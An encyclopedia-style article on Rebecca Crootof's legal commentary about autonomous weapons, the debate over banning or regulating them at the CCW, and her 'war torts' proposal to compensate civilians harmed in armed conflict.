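# Rebecca Crootof's public commentary on autonomous weapons and technology law

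## Who Rebecca Crootof is and what the public commentary consists of

Rebecca Crootof is a professor at the University of Richmond School of Law who writes about new technology, armed conflict and legal liability for harm. Her academic work consists mostly of long law review articles, several of them on autonomous weapons, which newspapers often call "killer robots". Since 2015 she has also presented the arguments of these articles to people who are unlikely to read law reviews, through short posts on law blogs, podcasts and interviews. According to her contributor profile on Just Security, a site about national security law, she argues in much of her writing for using law to reduce the harms that technology fosters, above all harm to civilians in war.

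### Career

According to her faculty page at the University of Richmond School of Law, Rebecca Crootof studied English with a minor in mathematics at Pomona College, earned a law degree at Yale and clerked for two federal judges. She then returned to Yale for a doctorate and graduated in the first class of PhDs in law in the United States. Her dissertation, *Keeping Pace*, is about how technology changes international law, both by creating a need for new rules and by altering how the sources of law (treaties, custom, informal guidance) develop and affect one another. Her interest in the sources of law partly explains why, in her later commentary, she often spends as much effort on which kind of legal instrument could keep up with a technology as on what the rule should be.

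From 2016 to 2019 Crootof was executive director of the Information Society Project, a Yale Law School centre for the study of law and new technology. She moved to Richmond in 2019 as an assistant professor and became a full professor in 2024. That year she was also the first ELSI Visiting Scholar at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research agency, and special assistant to its director. ELSI stands for ethical, legal and societal implications, and the idea is to study them while a technology is still in development. Since 2018 she had also been a legal and ethical consultant to the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit that does research for the Pentagon.

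Through these jobs, Crootof had worked with the American defence establishment for years before she criticised the Pentagon at length in 2026. She assumes that armed forces will go on acquiring autonomous and AI-based systems, and she does not call for an outright ban on them in any of the Lawfare posts.

### The posts, the podcasts and the articles behind them

The core of Crootof's public commentary is six posts on Lawfare, a website on law and national security that the Lawfare Institute publishes in cooperation with the Brookings Institution. Each post starts from something in the news. In November 2015, Human Rights Watch and a Harvard law clinic had just cited the treaty ban on permanently blinding lasers as a model for banning autonomous weapons, and Crootof replied with *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent* (2015). She wrote *The DNC Hack Demonstrates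 the Need for Cyber-Specific Deterrents* (2017) shortly after the Obama administration imposed sanctions on Russia over the hacking of the Democratic National Committee (DNC), when many commentators were calling the sanctions feeble.

Crootof wrote the third post, *An Opportunity to Change the Conversation on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2017), with Frauke Renz, then a doctoral candidate working on state accountability. A meeting of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the United Nations forum where states discuss autonomous weapons, had been cancelled for lack of funds, and Crootof and Renz saw this as a chance to discuss something other than a ban. *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms* (2019) came out as OpenAI was about to release the full version of GPT-2, a language model it had held back for months for fear of misuse. Ukraine's demand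 that Russia pay for what it had destroyed prompted *The Case for War Torts* (2022). The latest post, *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (2026), followed a strike on an Iranian elementary school.

Most of these draw on longer articles. In *The Killer Robots Are Here* (2015), in the *Cardozo Law Review*, Crootof defines autonomous weapons and examines the history of weapons bans. In *War Torts* (2022), in the *New York University Law Review*, she proposes that states compensate civilians for harm in war, and in *Implementing War Torts* (2023) she discusses how such a scheme might work.

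| Lawfare post | Question it answers | Law review article it draws on |
|---|---|---|
| Crootof, November 2015 | Is the ban on blinding lasers a good model for a ban on autonomous weapons? | *The Killer Robots Are Here* |
| Crootof, January 2017 | Why did the United States respond so mildly to the DNC hack? | *International Cybertorts* (2018), then forthcoming |
| Crootof and Renz, June 2017 | What should states do about autonomous weapons if a treaty ban is unlikely? | *The Killer Robots Are Here* |
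| Crootof, October 2019 | When should AI researchers hold back their results? | None |
| Crootof, December 2022 | Who should compensate civilians for harm in war? | *War Torts* and *Implementing War Torts* |
| Crootof, April 2026 | Is AI to blame when the US military hits the wrong target? | None named; continues the argument of *War Torts* |

Unlike the other posts, the 2019 post does not condense an article of Crootof's own, and it is closer to a list of questions for a profession than to a legal argument. Her closing note thanks several people for conversations, including Miles Brundage and Jack Clark, who both worked at OpenAI, the company whose decision she was discussing. She also credits a grant from the Carnegie Corporation to the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. She is kinder to OpenAI in the post than many of the company's critics were at the time, and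 readers should know who she had been talking to, though neither the conversations nor the grant makes the post wrong. The April 2026 post is related to *War Torts* and also to *Humans in the Loop* (2023), an article Crootof wrote with W. Nicholson Price and others, which shares a subject with the post's passages on human operators.

Her faculty page lists eleven further posts on seven other sites. On Just Security and on Lawfire, a Duke University blog, she continues the argument about autonomous weapons, with one post on why comparisons to a weapon, a combatant, a child or an animal all fail and another on the Red Cross's change of position in 2021. On Opinio Juris, an international law blog, she wrote in 2024 about accountability for military AI before and after its use. Her pieces for JOTWELL, where scholars recommend each other's recent work, show her engaging with ideas that conflict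 with her own. In one from October 2022, the month *War Torts* appeared, she presented an argument for leaving accountability gaps open.

She has also defended her views in person, in an April 2018 debate at Yale on whether existing law is sufficient for autonomous weapons. Her opponent described the debate in Duke University's *Autonomous weapons and the law* (2018).

The podcasts mainly add an account of her year at DARPA, which none of the six Lawfare posts describes. In Lawfare's *Rebecca Crootof on AI, DARPA, and the ELSI Framework* (2024), she talks with Kevin Frazier for about 45 minutes about that job, the prospect of an AI arms race, and the value of mixing disciplines inside research institutions. Two episodes of DARPA's podcast from the spring of 2024 introduce the ELSI work.

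Crootof discusses her motives in interviews but mostly keeps them out of her legal writing. In *The technology battlefield*, a 2023 profile in Richmond Law Magazine, she traces her interest in law and technology to the science fiction paperbacks from the 1950s and 1960s that her father kept in the attic. In those stories, people in unfamiliar settings still behaved like people, "for better and for worse". "I really liked thinking about humans in new situations", she told the magazine. She also thanks Mark Crootof for her love of science fiction in the acknowledgements to the 2015 article, and in the 2019 post she recommends that AI researchers make a habit of inventing scenarios in the style of the television series *Black Mirror*.

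### One strike told three ways

Nearly all of Crootof's commentary on war rests on distinctions within international humanitarian law (also called the law of armed conflict), which governs conduct in war. The same deaths can be a war crime, a lawful by-product of an attack or an accident for which nobody is held responsible, depending largely on what the attacker knew and intended.

Suppose that a commander orders a missile strike on a building in a town, and that the missile kills twelve civilians.

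In one version, the commander knows that only civilians live there and wants them dead. His attack breaks the principle of distinction, which requires combatants to "not make civilians the object of attack", as *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) quotes it. The commander has committed a war crime, and a court can imprison him for it. His state has also committed an internationally wrongful act, so it owes reparation under the rules of state responsibility.

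It owes that reparation to the other state, however, not to the families of the dead. Crootof explains that the victims' government may have political or economic reasons not to bring a claim, and that states regularly sign away their own nationals' claims in peace treaties. A government that does collect has no duty to pass the money on. Governments that want to help usually spend it on public projects, such as rebuilding schools and hospitals, which does little for a family that has lost its house or its breadwinner. A criminal conviction normally sends the commander to prison but gives no one a right to compensation.

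The case is different if the enemy keeps an ammunition store on the ground floor, civilians live upstairs, and the commander expects an attack to kill about a dozen of them. The civilians are still not a permissible target, but the store is. Their deaths would be incidental harm, meaning civilian harm that the attacker foresees from an attack on a military target. Such harm is lawful if it is not excessive compared with the expected military advantage. There is no fixed ratio, so a store that supplies a whole offensive might justify an attack that a few crates of rifle rounds would not. If the commander stays within the limit, he has committed no crime, his state has done no wrong, and nobody owes the survivors anything.

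In the last version, the commander believes the building is an enemy headquarters, but the staff moved out a month ago, families moved in, and the intelligence officers missed the change. These deaths are accidental harm because nobody intended or expected them. International humanitarian law excuses a mistake only if it was subjectively and objectively reasonable, which means roughly that the commander honestly believed the building was a headquarters and a sensible officer with the same information could have believed it too. War is confusing enough that many mistakes pass this test. If this one does, there is usually no one to hold liable.

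Crootof considers two existing rules weak safeguards against such accidents. States must review new weapons before fielding them, but reviewers need only establish that a weapon *can* be used lawfully, and weapons don't have to meet a safety standard as cars and drugs do. Attackers must also take feasible precautions to spare civilians, but the standard is low, and lawyers rarely interpret this duty as covering mistakes. Crootof quotes the US *Law of War Manual*, in which the Pentagon states that "mere poor military judgment" does not by itself violate the duty.

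An unreasonable mistake is no excuse, so the state may have committed a wrongful act and owe reparation, but a criminal conviction still requires that somebody acted wilfully. In the April 2026 post, Crootof calls these standards appropriate but objects to the "legal loophole for accidents" they leave. Her proposal, the war tort, would make the state pay the civilians whether or not anyone had broken the law.

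In both the 2022 article and the post based on it, Crootof writes that no entity is liable for "lawful but unintended harmful acts". The word "unintended" can mislead because it has to cover both the second and third versions of the strike, which are morally rather different. The commander who hit the ammunition store knew that people upstairs would probably die and decided that the target was worth it, whereas the one who hit the former headquarters would have called off the attack had he known. Crootof distinguishes the two cases in the body of the post, but her phrase does not, and someone might well think that a state should pay for one and not the other.

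### What counts as an autonomous weapon system

In *The Killer Robots Are Here*, Crootof defines an autonomous weapon system as a weapon system "capable of independently selecting and engaging targets" based on "conclusions derived from gathered information and preprogrammed constraints". The gathered information would come from sensors such as radar or cameras. The constraints are limits people set in advance, such as where the weapon may operate and what kinds of objects it may attack.

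Crootof's test for autonomy is whether a human must take an affirmative action before the weapon uses lethal force against a *specific* target. People still decide to launch a missile or lay a sea mine, but a missile that then selects which vehicle to hit is autonomous, because no human chose that vehicle. A remotely piloted drone is not autonomous by her definition, because its operator chooses the targets. Neither is a system whose software only proposes targets for a person to approve. That person is the "human in the loop", and much of what worries Crootof in 2026 concerns arrangements of this kind.

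The Pentagon's definition is close to hers. Its directive on the subject, which Hammerton quotes in *LAWS Need Laws*, defines an autonomous weapon as one that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The main difference is Crootof's clause about conclusions and information. It seems to exclude the simplest devices, such as a mine that explodes when stepped on, but include the Chinese and Russian sea mines on her list, which determine when to release a torpedo and against what.

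By that definition, autonomous weapons were already in service in 2015. Besides the mines, Crootof pointed to fire-and-forget missiles held by Israel and Britain, and to systems that Israel, Russia and South Korea reportedly used to patrol borders and bases. Almost nobody else writing at the time agreed. Human Rights Watch, which wanted a ban, said that fully autonomous weapons did not exist yet, and Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher, who opposed one, said that none had got past the design stage.

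This was largely a disagreement about the word "autonomous". People who called a missile defence system "automated" and a future robot "autonomous" were describing the same hardware as Crootof, but they set a higher threshold for autonomy. She concedes that any legal definition serves a purpose. Hers serves the debate over a ban, because if lawful autonomous weapons are already in use, the whole class can hardly be unlawful by nature. Others find broad definitions unhelpful. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, which defends these weapons, argues that critics rely on an overly broad definition.

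In *War Torts* (2016), an earlier article with the same main title as the 2022 one, Crootof observes that an autonomous weapon might sink a cruise ship, destroy a village or bring down a passenger jet without anyone acting intentionally or recklessly. Such an event would look from outside like the first version of the imagined strike, but in law it would be much closer to the last, because a war crime requires a person who acted wilfully and here there might be none.

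## Whether autonomous weapons should be banned or regulated

### The case for a ban

In October 1995 the members of the CCW banned lasers designed to blind people permanently, before any army had used one in battle. In *Precedent for Preemption* (2015), Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic asked CCW members to do the same for "fully autonomous weapons", meaning weapons that would select and engage targets without meaningful human control.

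Much of their case is that states had similar worries about blinding lasers and acted on them. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) warned in 1995 that a blinding laser would cost no more than a rifle, and experts expected terrorists and repressive governments to get hold of such weapons. In 2015 thousands of AI and robotics researchers similarly predicted that autonomous weapons would become the "Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". The likely spread of blinding lasers gave even the strongest armies a selfish reason to agree to give them up. Participants at a 1991 ICRC meeting estimated that rich countries would have the weapon to themselves for 20 or 30 years at most. According to Human Rights Watch, this helped persuade militaries that they would be better off if nobody had blinding lasers than if everybody did. The United States had already invested in them, and gave them up on condition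 that it could keep lasers for targeting and range-finding.

The campaigners also made a legal argument based on the Martens Clause, which has appeared in treaties on war since 1899. Under the clause, people not covered by a specific rule are still protected by "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". Some lawyers thought general principles like these already made blinding lasers unlawful. Sweden agreed but still wanted a protocol, because general principles rarely settle whether a particular new weapon is legal.

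Human Rights Watch and the clinic admit that blinding lasers are one kind of device and would not have changed warfare much, whereas autonomous weapons are a broad class that might revolutionise it and set off an arms race. They conclude that these differences make an early ban "even more pressing".

### Crootof's twelve factors

Crootof replied on Lawfare the same month. She agrees that the laser ban is by far the most successful ban on a new weapon, since no state that joined has broken it and no state at all has used such a laser in armed conflict. But she disputes that campaigners can repeat this success with autonomous weapons, which are very different. She had previously identified eight characteristics that successful bans share, based on the history of weapons bans, and Sean Watts, in a similar study, had found seven factors that make a weapon easier to regulate. She merges them into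 a list of twelve. The table compares her remarks on the two weapons, with a dash where she makes no specific point about lasers.

| A ban is likelier to succeed if... | Permanently blinding lasers | Autonomous weapon systems |
|---|---|---|
| the weapon is ineffective | Possibly effective, but not uniquely so | Uniquely effective where people could not survive or react in time |
| other means can achieve a similar military aim | Yes: "dazzlers", which blind temporarily | Not in those situations |
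| the weapon is not novel and its effects are well understood | Effects predictable and limited | No other weapon acts as independently |
| states have regulated it, or similar weapons, before | – | No |
| it is unlikely to disrupt society or warfare | Little disruption, as Human Rights Watch concedes | Significant potential for disruption |
| no state has yet integrated it into its forces | No use in combat | Already in use |
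| it causes superfluous injury, given current medical care | Probably, since dazzlers would often do | Not necessarily: it mainly delivers other munitions |
| it is inherently indiscriminate | – | No |
| it is notorious enough to stir the public and campaigners | Yes | Yes |
| states are committed to regulating it | – | Most states that have such weapons are uninterested or opposed |
| the ban is clear and narrow | Yes | No agreed line between current weapons and "fully" autonomous ones |
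| others can identify violations | – | Extremely difficult, partly because autonomy is hidden |

Crootof finds that pressure from civil society is the only factor favouring a ban on autonomous weapons. She doesn't count every other factor against a ban, because she considers some irrelevant or inconclusive.

Crootof thinks states accepted the ban on blinding lasers mostly because they had to give up very little. They also knew exactly what they were giving up. They kept their dazzlers, and they may still use lasers for sighting even if these accidentally blind someone. They may also build lasers that kill, and Crootof calls it "morally bizarre" to allow those while forbidding lasers that blind. A ban on autonomous weapons would require states to give up the only weapon that can do certain jobs, without knowing clearly what the ban covered. She therefore groups autonomous weapons with crossbows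 and submarines, which earlier generations failed to ban.

### How far past bans are a guide

The list has some problems as a way of predicting what states will do. Crootof gives the factors no weights, and several overlap, since a weapon with no substitute will usually also be effective and disruptive. The factor about state commitment comes close to restating the outcome, because a ban succeeds when states commit to it. Anti-personnel landmines are also an awkward case, because armies all over the world held them when most states agreed to ban them in 1997.

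A more serious difficulty is that some of the factors change during a campaign. The history in *Precedent for Preemption* shows this, although the paper doesn't use it against Crootof. In 1995 both China and the United States were developing lasers to injure eyesight. By then the ICRC had held four expert meetings and run a publicity campaign with photographs of soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War. Someone who applied the twelve factors in 1989 would have found little commitment from states and no narrow text, because diplomats had not yet written one. Campaigners have less influence over military usefulness and the lack of a substitute, the two factors on which Crootof's case is strongest.

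Most of the factors on the list have no bearing on whether states *ought* to ban autonomous weapons. The exceptions are superfluous injury and indiscriminate effects, which are existing legal grounds for condemning a weapon. A ban on an ineffective weapon, by contrast, is easy to get because it achieves little. Human Rights Watch argues that the revolutionary character of autonomous weapons makes a ban more urgent. That argument concerns how much a ban would be worth, while Crootof's concerns how likely one is, so they can both be right. An unlikely ban may still be worth pursuing if it would achieve enough, unless the attempt uses up time and goodwill that could have gone into something more achievable.

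Crootof thought that states should regulate autonomous weapons. She worried about hackers, about harmful acts for which no one could be held accountable, and about wars becoming politically easier to start, which would further increase the U.S. president's power over them. She argued that states may regulate weapons they won't prohibit, as they did with nuclear weapons. She preferred that they negotiate a framework convention, a general treaty to which they can add protocols on particular subjects such as proliferation. Failing that, she supported Human Rights Watch's request for an expert group under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons.

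### From a new treaty to non-binding guidance

In a 2016 post for Just Security, *Weapon, Combatant, Child, Animal*, Crootof explained why she thought new law was necessary. Lawyers usually apply existing rules to a new technology by analogy, but she argued that no analogy fits autonomous weapons.

Autonomous systems are commonly compared to either weapons or soldiers. The law on weapons deals with design, and a weapon is either lawful or unlawful. The law on combatants deals with conduct, through training and punishment, and the same soldier may act lawfully one day and unlawfully the next. The choice of analogy therefore nearly settles the argument. Considered as a weapon, an autonomous system passes the test of distinction because people can use it in a discriminate way, but considered as a combatant it fails because, as of 2016, it could not reliably tell a soldier from a civilian. Crootof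 observes that both camps switch between the two comparisons as it suits them, and admits that she has added to the confusion.

Child soldiers and animals are closer analogies to autonomous weapons, since both can act unpredictably and neither can be held liable for war crimes. But the ban on child soldiers exists to protect children, and robots don't need that protection. The best match may be the dogs that armies trained to carry explosives under tanks in the Second World War, but there is hardly any law on fighting animals to borrow. All four analogies also suggest a single body, while an autonomous weapon might be a computer virus or a swarm of drones. Each drone in a swarm might pass a legal review even though the swarm as a whole was a new way of waging war. Crootof (2018) makes the argument at length in the *Harvard National Security Journal*.

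In the post, she proposed a "Convention on Certain Unconventional Warfighters", to be negotiated outside the CCW because she thought the CCW setting encouraged everyone to think of ordinary weapons. This proposal is in tension with her 2015 reply to Human Rights Watch, which she criticised for arguing from the novelty of these weapons to the need for a ban without asking whether novelty would make states less willing to agree. Her post, a year later, also argued from novelty to the need for a new treaty, and it covered the political obstacles in half a sentence.

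By June 2017, Crootof had scaled back her goals. She and Renz call a treaty ban a "moonshot", partly because of the twelve factors and partly because there was no accepted definition of autonomous weapons, so diplomats could not tell whether they were discussing weapons already in wide use or a hypothetical future technology. They also doubt that a treaty is the right instrument. States value treaties for their stability, but a treaty about one technology can soon become outdated, especially if its drafters didn't yet understand the technology.

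Crootof and Renz's model is a working group on private military companies that the UN Human Rights Council set up in 2010 to "consider the possibility of elaborating" international rules, with a binding instrument as one option. In seven years the group made little progress towards a binding instrument, but they say its reports became foundational for states writing national rules. They want a similar group for autonomous weapons that includes industry, academics and campaigners. They argue that without its guidance, states would have nothing in the near term. The guidance would bind no one at first, but it might later become the basis of a treaty or part of customary international law, which arises when states consistently follow a practice and come to regard it as legally required.

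The analogy with private military companies is weaker than they suggest. A government that adopts guidance on contractors, or follows the UN's principles on business and human rights (their other example of influential soft law), is restraining someone else. With autonomous weapons, the government would have to restrain its own armed forces, and the states with the most to give up are the ones whose practice would matter most in forming a custom. Some treaties on technology also age well. The laser protocol has, probably because its drafters based its wording on an injury, permanent blindness, so improvements in lasers don't make it obsolete.

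### Dunlap's challenge

Charles Dunlap, a retired Air Force general who teaches law at Duke, argued from the other side in the 2018 debate at Yale. On Duke's Lawfire blog, he says states should hold every weapon strictly to the existing law of war and not write special rules for each invention. He argues that rules for one technology capture a "snapshot" of it and may do harm as the science advances. Crootof and Renz had used nearly the same argument against a treaty, but they wanted flexible guidance instead, while Dunlap thinks the general rules are enough.

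An example in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* supports him. Suppose an army uses an autonomous anti-tank weapon that sometimes mistakes heavy construction vehicles for tanks. This may not matter on a battlefield without civilians, but it could make an attack near a building site unlawful, unless destroying the tanks was important enough and no more discriminating weapon was available. The paper argues that existing law can handle this because it governs how people use a weapon and doesn't require a judgment on the weapon itself.

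Dunlap also worries about what happens if respected lawyers say the law has a gap. China had declined to clarify how the law on the use of force applies to cyber warfare, and Russia's chief of staff had spoken of destroying an enemy's economy. States like these might welcome hearing that existing rules don't cover autonomous weapons. Crootof doesn't answer this concern in her posts from 2015 to 2017. It is a real drawback of her position, though a modest one if the new rules explicitly build on the existing ones.

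According to Dunlap, the debate made clear that Crootof was not asking anyone to abandon the law of war. She seemed to him to be concerned with norms for testing autonomous weapons and with state responsibility when one causes unintended harm. With her position "cabined in that way", he writes, they agreed on much. This summary by her opponent describes a smaller programme than the new convention she had proposed in 2016, though it fits the direction of her later work on compensation. Dunlap also conceded that the UN talks might help norms on testing to develop, which is close to what Crootof and Renz wanted from them. He still called efforts to ban autonomous weapons "profoundly ill-conceived", because he expects the speed of future combat to make such weapons irresistible.

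### The Red Cross's proposal

In May 2021 the ICRC called for new binding rules on autonomous weapons. *ICRC calls for new legal rules on autonomous weapons*, by Article 36, a British group that campaigns on weapons, describes a three-part proposal: a ban on unpredictable systems, a ban on systems that target people, and limits on the design and use of the rest. Human Rights Watch (2021) presented it as a call to ban fully autonomous weapons. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security told Defense One (2021) that the position was nuanced, that many states would probably be guided by it, and that the debate might now turn to what "unpredictable" means.

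Crootof returned to the subject twice that year, on the podcast *Tech Refactored* and in a Lawfire essay. The essay's title, *Changing the Conversation*, echoes that of her 2017 post with Renz. Lawfire also published an opposing view by Brian Cox of Cornell, titled *In Backing Future Autonomous Weapons Ban, the ICRC Appears Intent on Repeating Past Mistakes*.

The twelve factors are a weaker argument against the ICRC's proposal than against the one Crootof answered in 2015. A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would be narrower and would let armies keep missile defences and anti-tank weapons, including for some uses where a human could not replace the machine. However, inspectors would still struggle to tell from the outside what a system's software was set to attack.

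The lack of a definition is also less of an obstacle than it was. By March 2026, the ICRC (2026) could say that "many States" shared its definition, which is much the same as the Pentagon's. But this definition covers ship defences that navies have used for decades, so diplomats still have to decide which autonomous weapons are objectionable.

### The 2017 forecast and the CCW record

In 2015 Human Rights Watch hoped for a negotiating mandate by December 2016 and a finished ban a year or two later, but neither came. In 2019 the CCW's members endorsed eleven non-binding guiding principles, the kind of outcome Crootof and Renz had predicted.

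The issue came up most recently at the CCW's review conference in Geneva in November 2026, where seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed starting negotiations on rules. About 100 of the 128 members wanted those rules to be binding, according to *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* puts the count at 98 by the middle of the week.

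According to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026), Russia began by objecting to the agenda, and the United States then proposed five years of talks on optional guidelines. In *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, Stanciuc (2026) cites two European diplomats as saying that Britain, Israel, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also resisted binding rules. At 4:30 on the Saturday morning, the negotiators announced a compromise. States will "elaborate" an instrument, and a group of experts will report in 2028, but it is still undecided whether the instrument will be binding. The UN's disarmament chief called this a "significant achievement" in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), while the ICRC (2026) regretted that there was no clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

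Crootof and Renz were right that a treaty ban was a long way off. The conference agreed on something like the working group they had recommended, with a somewhat firmer mandate than the working group on private military companies had.

Other parts of their argument have held up less well. They wrote that the debate over whether to ban autonomous weapons was keeping states from a more useful discussion of how to regulate them. By 2026 most states had moved on to that discussion, and the main dispute in Geneva was whether the rules should be binding or optional. The talks still stalled, which suggests that the word "ban" was never the main obstacle. Many of the countries that held out were military powers resisting binding regulation, which Crootof herself had called the ideal in 2015. Her suggestion that states may regulate what they will not prohibit has so far held for most of the CCW's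 members but not for those with the most advanced weapons.

The CCW also decides by consensus, so a single government can stop an agreement that all the others want. In 2016 Crootof had a different reason for wanting another forum, but the veto is probably the better reason. States that favour binding rules could write a treaty elsewhere, as they did for landmines, though Russia and the United States would be unlikely to sign it.

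## Who should pay for harm in war and from state cyber operations

### From autonomous weapons to all civilian harm

Even a strict treaty on autonomous weapons would do little for people such a weapon had already hurt. Criminal courts could not help them if nobody acted wilfully, and Crootof calls this an accountability gap in *War Torts* (2016). In the literature McDougall reviews in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Accountability* (2019), some experts expect no such gap, and others see one but don't consider it a problem.

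Crootof opposes closing the gap by prosecuting commanders for negligence, because lethal accidents are so common in war that every commander would become a war criminal. Prosecutors would then either charge nobody or seem to be choosing defendants for political reasons. She prefers tort law, which makes people pay for harm they cause whether or not they committed a crime. Modern tort law grew out of the Industrial Revolution, when machines began to injure large numbers of people unintentionally.

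Crootof wanted states to be strictly liable for their autonomous weapons, so they would have to pay for harm even if they took all reasonable care. Under a negligence rule, victims could almost never prove who had been careless, since large teams write the software and no single programmer knows all of it. A state could also avoid paying by taking care each time, however often it used the weapon. Under strict liability, each additional use could cost the state money, which gives it a reason to use the weapon less. The state's main defence would be that the victim had knowingly taken an unreasonable risk.

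In 2016, Crootof limited war torts to serious violations of international humanitarian law and left to future work whether states should also pay for other harm. In the 2022 article, Crootof concluded that states should pay for all civilian harm in armed conflict, whatever the weapon and whether or not the act was lawful.

This fixed a weakness in the first version. International humanitarian law excuses reasonable mistakes, so if a well-tested weapon misidentifies a cruise ship as a destroyer, there may be no violation, and the 2016 scheme might not have covered the case that inspired it. But the wider version would also require much more of states. Crootof could present the 2016 proposal as largely a clarification of existing law, while the 2022 one would give every army that fights near civilians a new obligation to pay.

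### The 2022 post

In *The Case for War Torts*, Crootof writes that under the current rules of state responsibility, compensation for harm to a civilian goes to the victim's government, which may keep it. She adds that governments are especially unlikely to look after civilians from politically marginal groups.

International criminal courts are no more promising. Victims generally have no say in whether prosecutors bring a case, and two judges of the International Criminal Court (ICC) have written that compensating all victims is "emphatically not the responsibility" of their court. By December 2022 the ICC had ordered reparations in three cases. Only the order in *Al Mahdi*, a case about the destruction of historic shrines in Timbuktu, included payments to individuals to cover their losses. By then 740 people had received money, so an international court evidently can pay individual victims.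 But the defendant had no funds, and a trust fund that depends largely on donations had to pay instead. Crootof expects this to be typical, because war criminals can rarely afford to pay for the damage they do.

Neither route is open if the attack was lawful, as it was for the family living above the ammunition store.

Crootof's statement that international law offers civilians no individual remedy is a little too bleak. According to *The right to reparation for victims of armed conflict*, a right centred on victims has been developing for thirty years through special bodies such as the United Nations Compensation Commission, which dealt with Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, and the Eritrea–Ethiopia Claims Commission. Crootof treats UN claims processing as a possible model, but she objects that each such body serves a single crisis, so a civilian's chances of a remedy depend on whether other governments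 care about that war.

She therefore proposes a permanent institution, open to civilians from all armed conflicts. Victims would get money for funerals, prostheses and repairs, and some acknowledgement of what happened to them. The institution would also collect reports of civilian harm in one place, where armed forces could learn from them. Crootof quotes the journalist Azmat Khan, who found that the same intelligence failures occurred "again and again" in American operations in the Middle East.

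In the post, Crootof also says that war torts would give states a legal incentive to spare civilians. But according to Haim Abraham in *Frameworks for Accountability* (2023), her 2022 article doubts that liability would directly make states more careful. Abraham's own research on tort claims against armed forces supports that doubt. Better information about mistakes is probably the more realistic way for war torts to save lives.

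### Three designs

| Design | Models that Crootof mentions | What it would offer civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Tribunal | International Court of Justice, ICC | A case against a particular state, a clearer account of what happened and a more personal award |
| Claims commission | UN claims processing | Faster and more certain payment, as from an insurer |
| Hybrid | The fund for victims of the September 11 attacks, workers' compensation | A choice between the two, or a mixture, such as a trial with easier rules of evidence |

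Crootof does not choose between these designs in the post. A tribunal would probably suit civilians poorly if they had to prove their case, because the evidence about why a missile hit their house is mostly in the attacker's files. A commission could pay them without that evidence, but it would learn less about what went wrong, and gathering that information is a main purpose of the scheme. The hybrid is attractive because a family could take the quick payment if it needed a new roof, or sue if it wanted to know why its children died.

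Whatever the design, Crootof would let national authorities handle claims first if they could do so effectively, much as the ICC defers to national courts. The post does not include Crootof's 2016 proposal for "International Representative Plaintiffs", independent lawyers who would sue on victims' behalf so that a case would not depend on a reluctant government or a family that could not afford lawyers.

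The post leaves the harder details to *Implementing War Torts*, where Crootof discusses who could claim and against whom, what kind of harm would qualify and how serious it would have to be, how closely the attack must have caused it, whether the state must have been at fault, and which defences and remedies to allow. The cost of the scheme depends on these details, since paying for deaths alone would be much cheaper than also paying for lost wages and trauma. Abraham points out that the 2022 article also leaves open whether civilians or their governments would hold the right to claim. If only governments did, which victims got anything would again depend on politics.

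### Would states agree to pay?

Crootof raised this problem herself in 2016. She cited Noah Sachs, a legal scholar who had studied treaties on liability for cross-border environmental damage. Governments had negotiated more than a dozen such treaties, but few had entered into force.

Crootof first argued that states should prefer to pay because, after a massacre by an autonomous weapon, people would demand a culprit and courts would stretch criminal law to convict someone. This was a fair argument for the 2016 scheme, but it doesn't apply to the wider one, because states have little reason to fear prosecutions for lawful airstrikes.

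Her second answer was that states object more to being blamed than to paying. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. Its Aegis combat system had mislabelled the plane as a fighter, and the crew authorised the shot despite data suggesting it was no threat. Crootof notes that the United States offered the families compensation shortly afterwards, and in 1996 it agreed to pay $61.8 million, but it never admitted fault. She argues that states might accept a war tort more readily if it carried no suggestion of crime.

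This is partly right, but states also like to control how much they pay. According to a figure Crootof cites, the United States paid civilians in Afghanistan and Iraq about $32 million between 2001 and the spring of 2007. That is roughly half of what it paid for the one airliner, after Iran sued it at the International Court of Justice. A war torts treaty would replace small, discretionary payments with an obligation, and the largest bills would go to the states that bomb most.

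In 2022 Crootof responded to doubts about feasibility by arguing that politics can change quickly. A year earlier, she wrote, the idea of trying senior Russian leaders for aggression had also seemed far-fetched.

### Paying for lawful harm

Abraham objects mainly on principle. Crootof argued in the 2022 article that domestic law often makes people pay for harm from lawful activities, such as owning a dog or putting on a fireworks show. Abraham replies that a dog's owner pays because the bite wrongs the victim, even though keeping a dog is permitted. In peacetime, people may not injure one another without consent or authority, but injuring people is part of the purpose of war, and the law accepts some civilian deaths as a consequence of attacking military targets. If the same strike were both permissible and a wrong that required reparation, he argues, international humanitarian law would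 contradict itself. He would limit compensation to violations of the law of war and give only states a right to it.

Crootof suggests that a court decide cases of fault and an administrative body compensate victims regardless of fault. Abraham calls this apt, but he thinks it turns her proposal from a new form of liability into a looser plan inspired by tort law. He seems to be right, though Crootof could concede the point without giving up much. The administrative body's payments would work like insurance and would not imply that the commander had done wrong. She would also keep the law of war crimes alongside war torts, so a state could not buy permission to kill civilians deliberately. Under Abraham's alternative, the family above the ammunition store would still receive no compensation.

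In October 2022 Crootof published a JOTWELL post, *The Argument for Not Closing Accountability Gaps*, recommending a paper by the philosopher John Danaher. Danaher accepts that machines will sometimes cause harm for which no person is responsible, but he denies that this is always bad. He argues that some choices are tragic because there are strong moral reasons on each side, and that whoever makes them may suffer for it or become a scapegoat. He thinks it can be better to hand such a choice to a machine, even if nobody is then responsible for the result. His example is content moderators, who look at traumatic material so that others don't have to. Crootof observes that a similar point could apply to drone operators.

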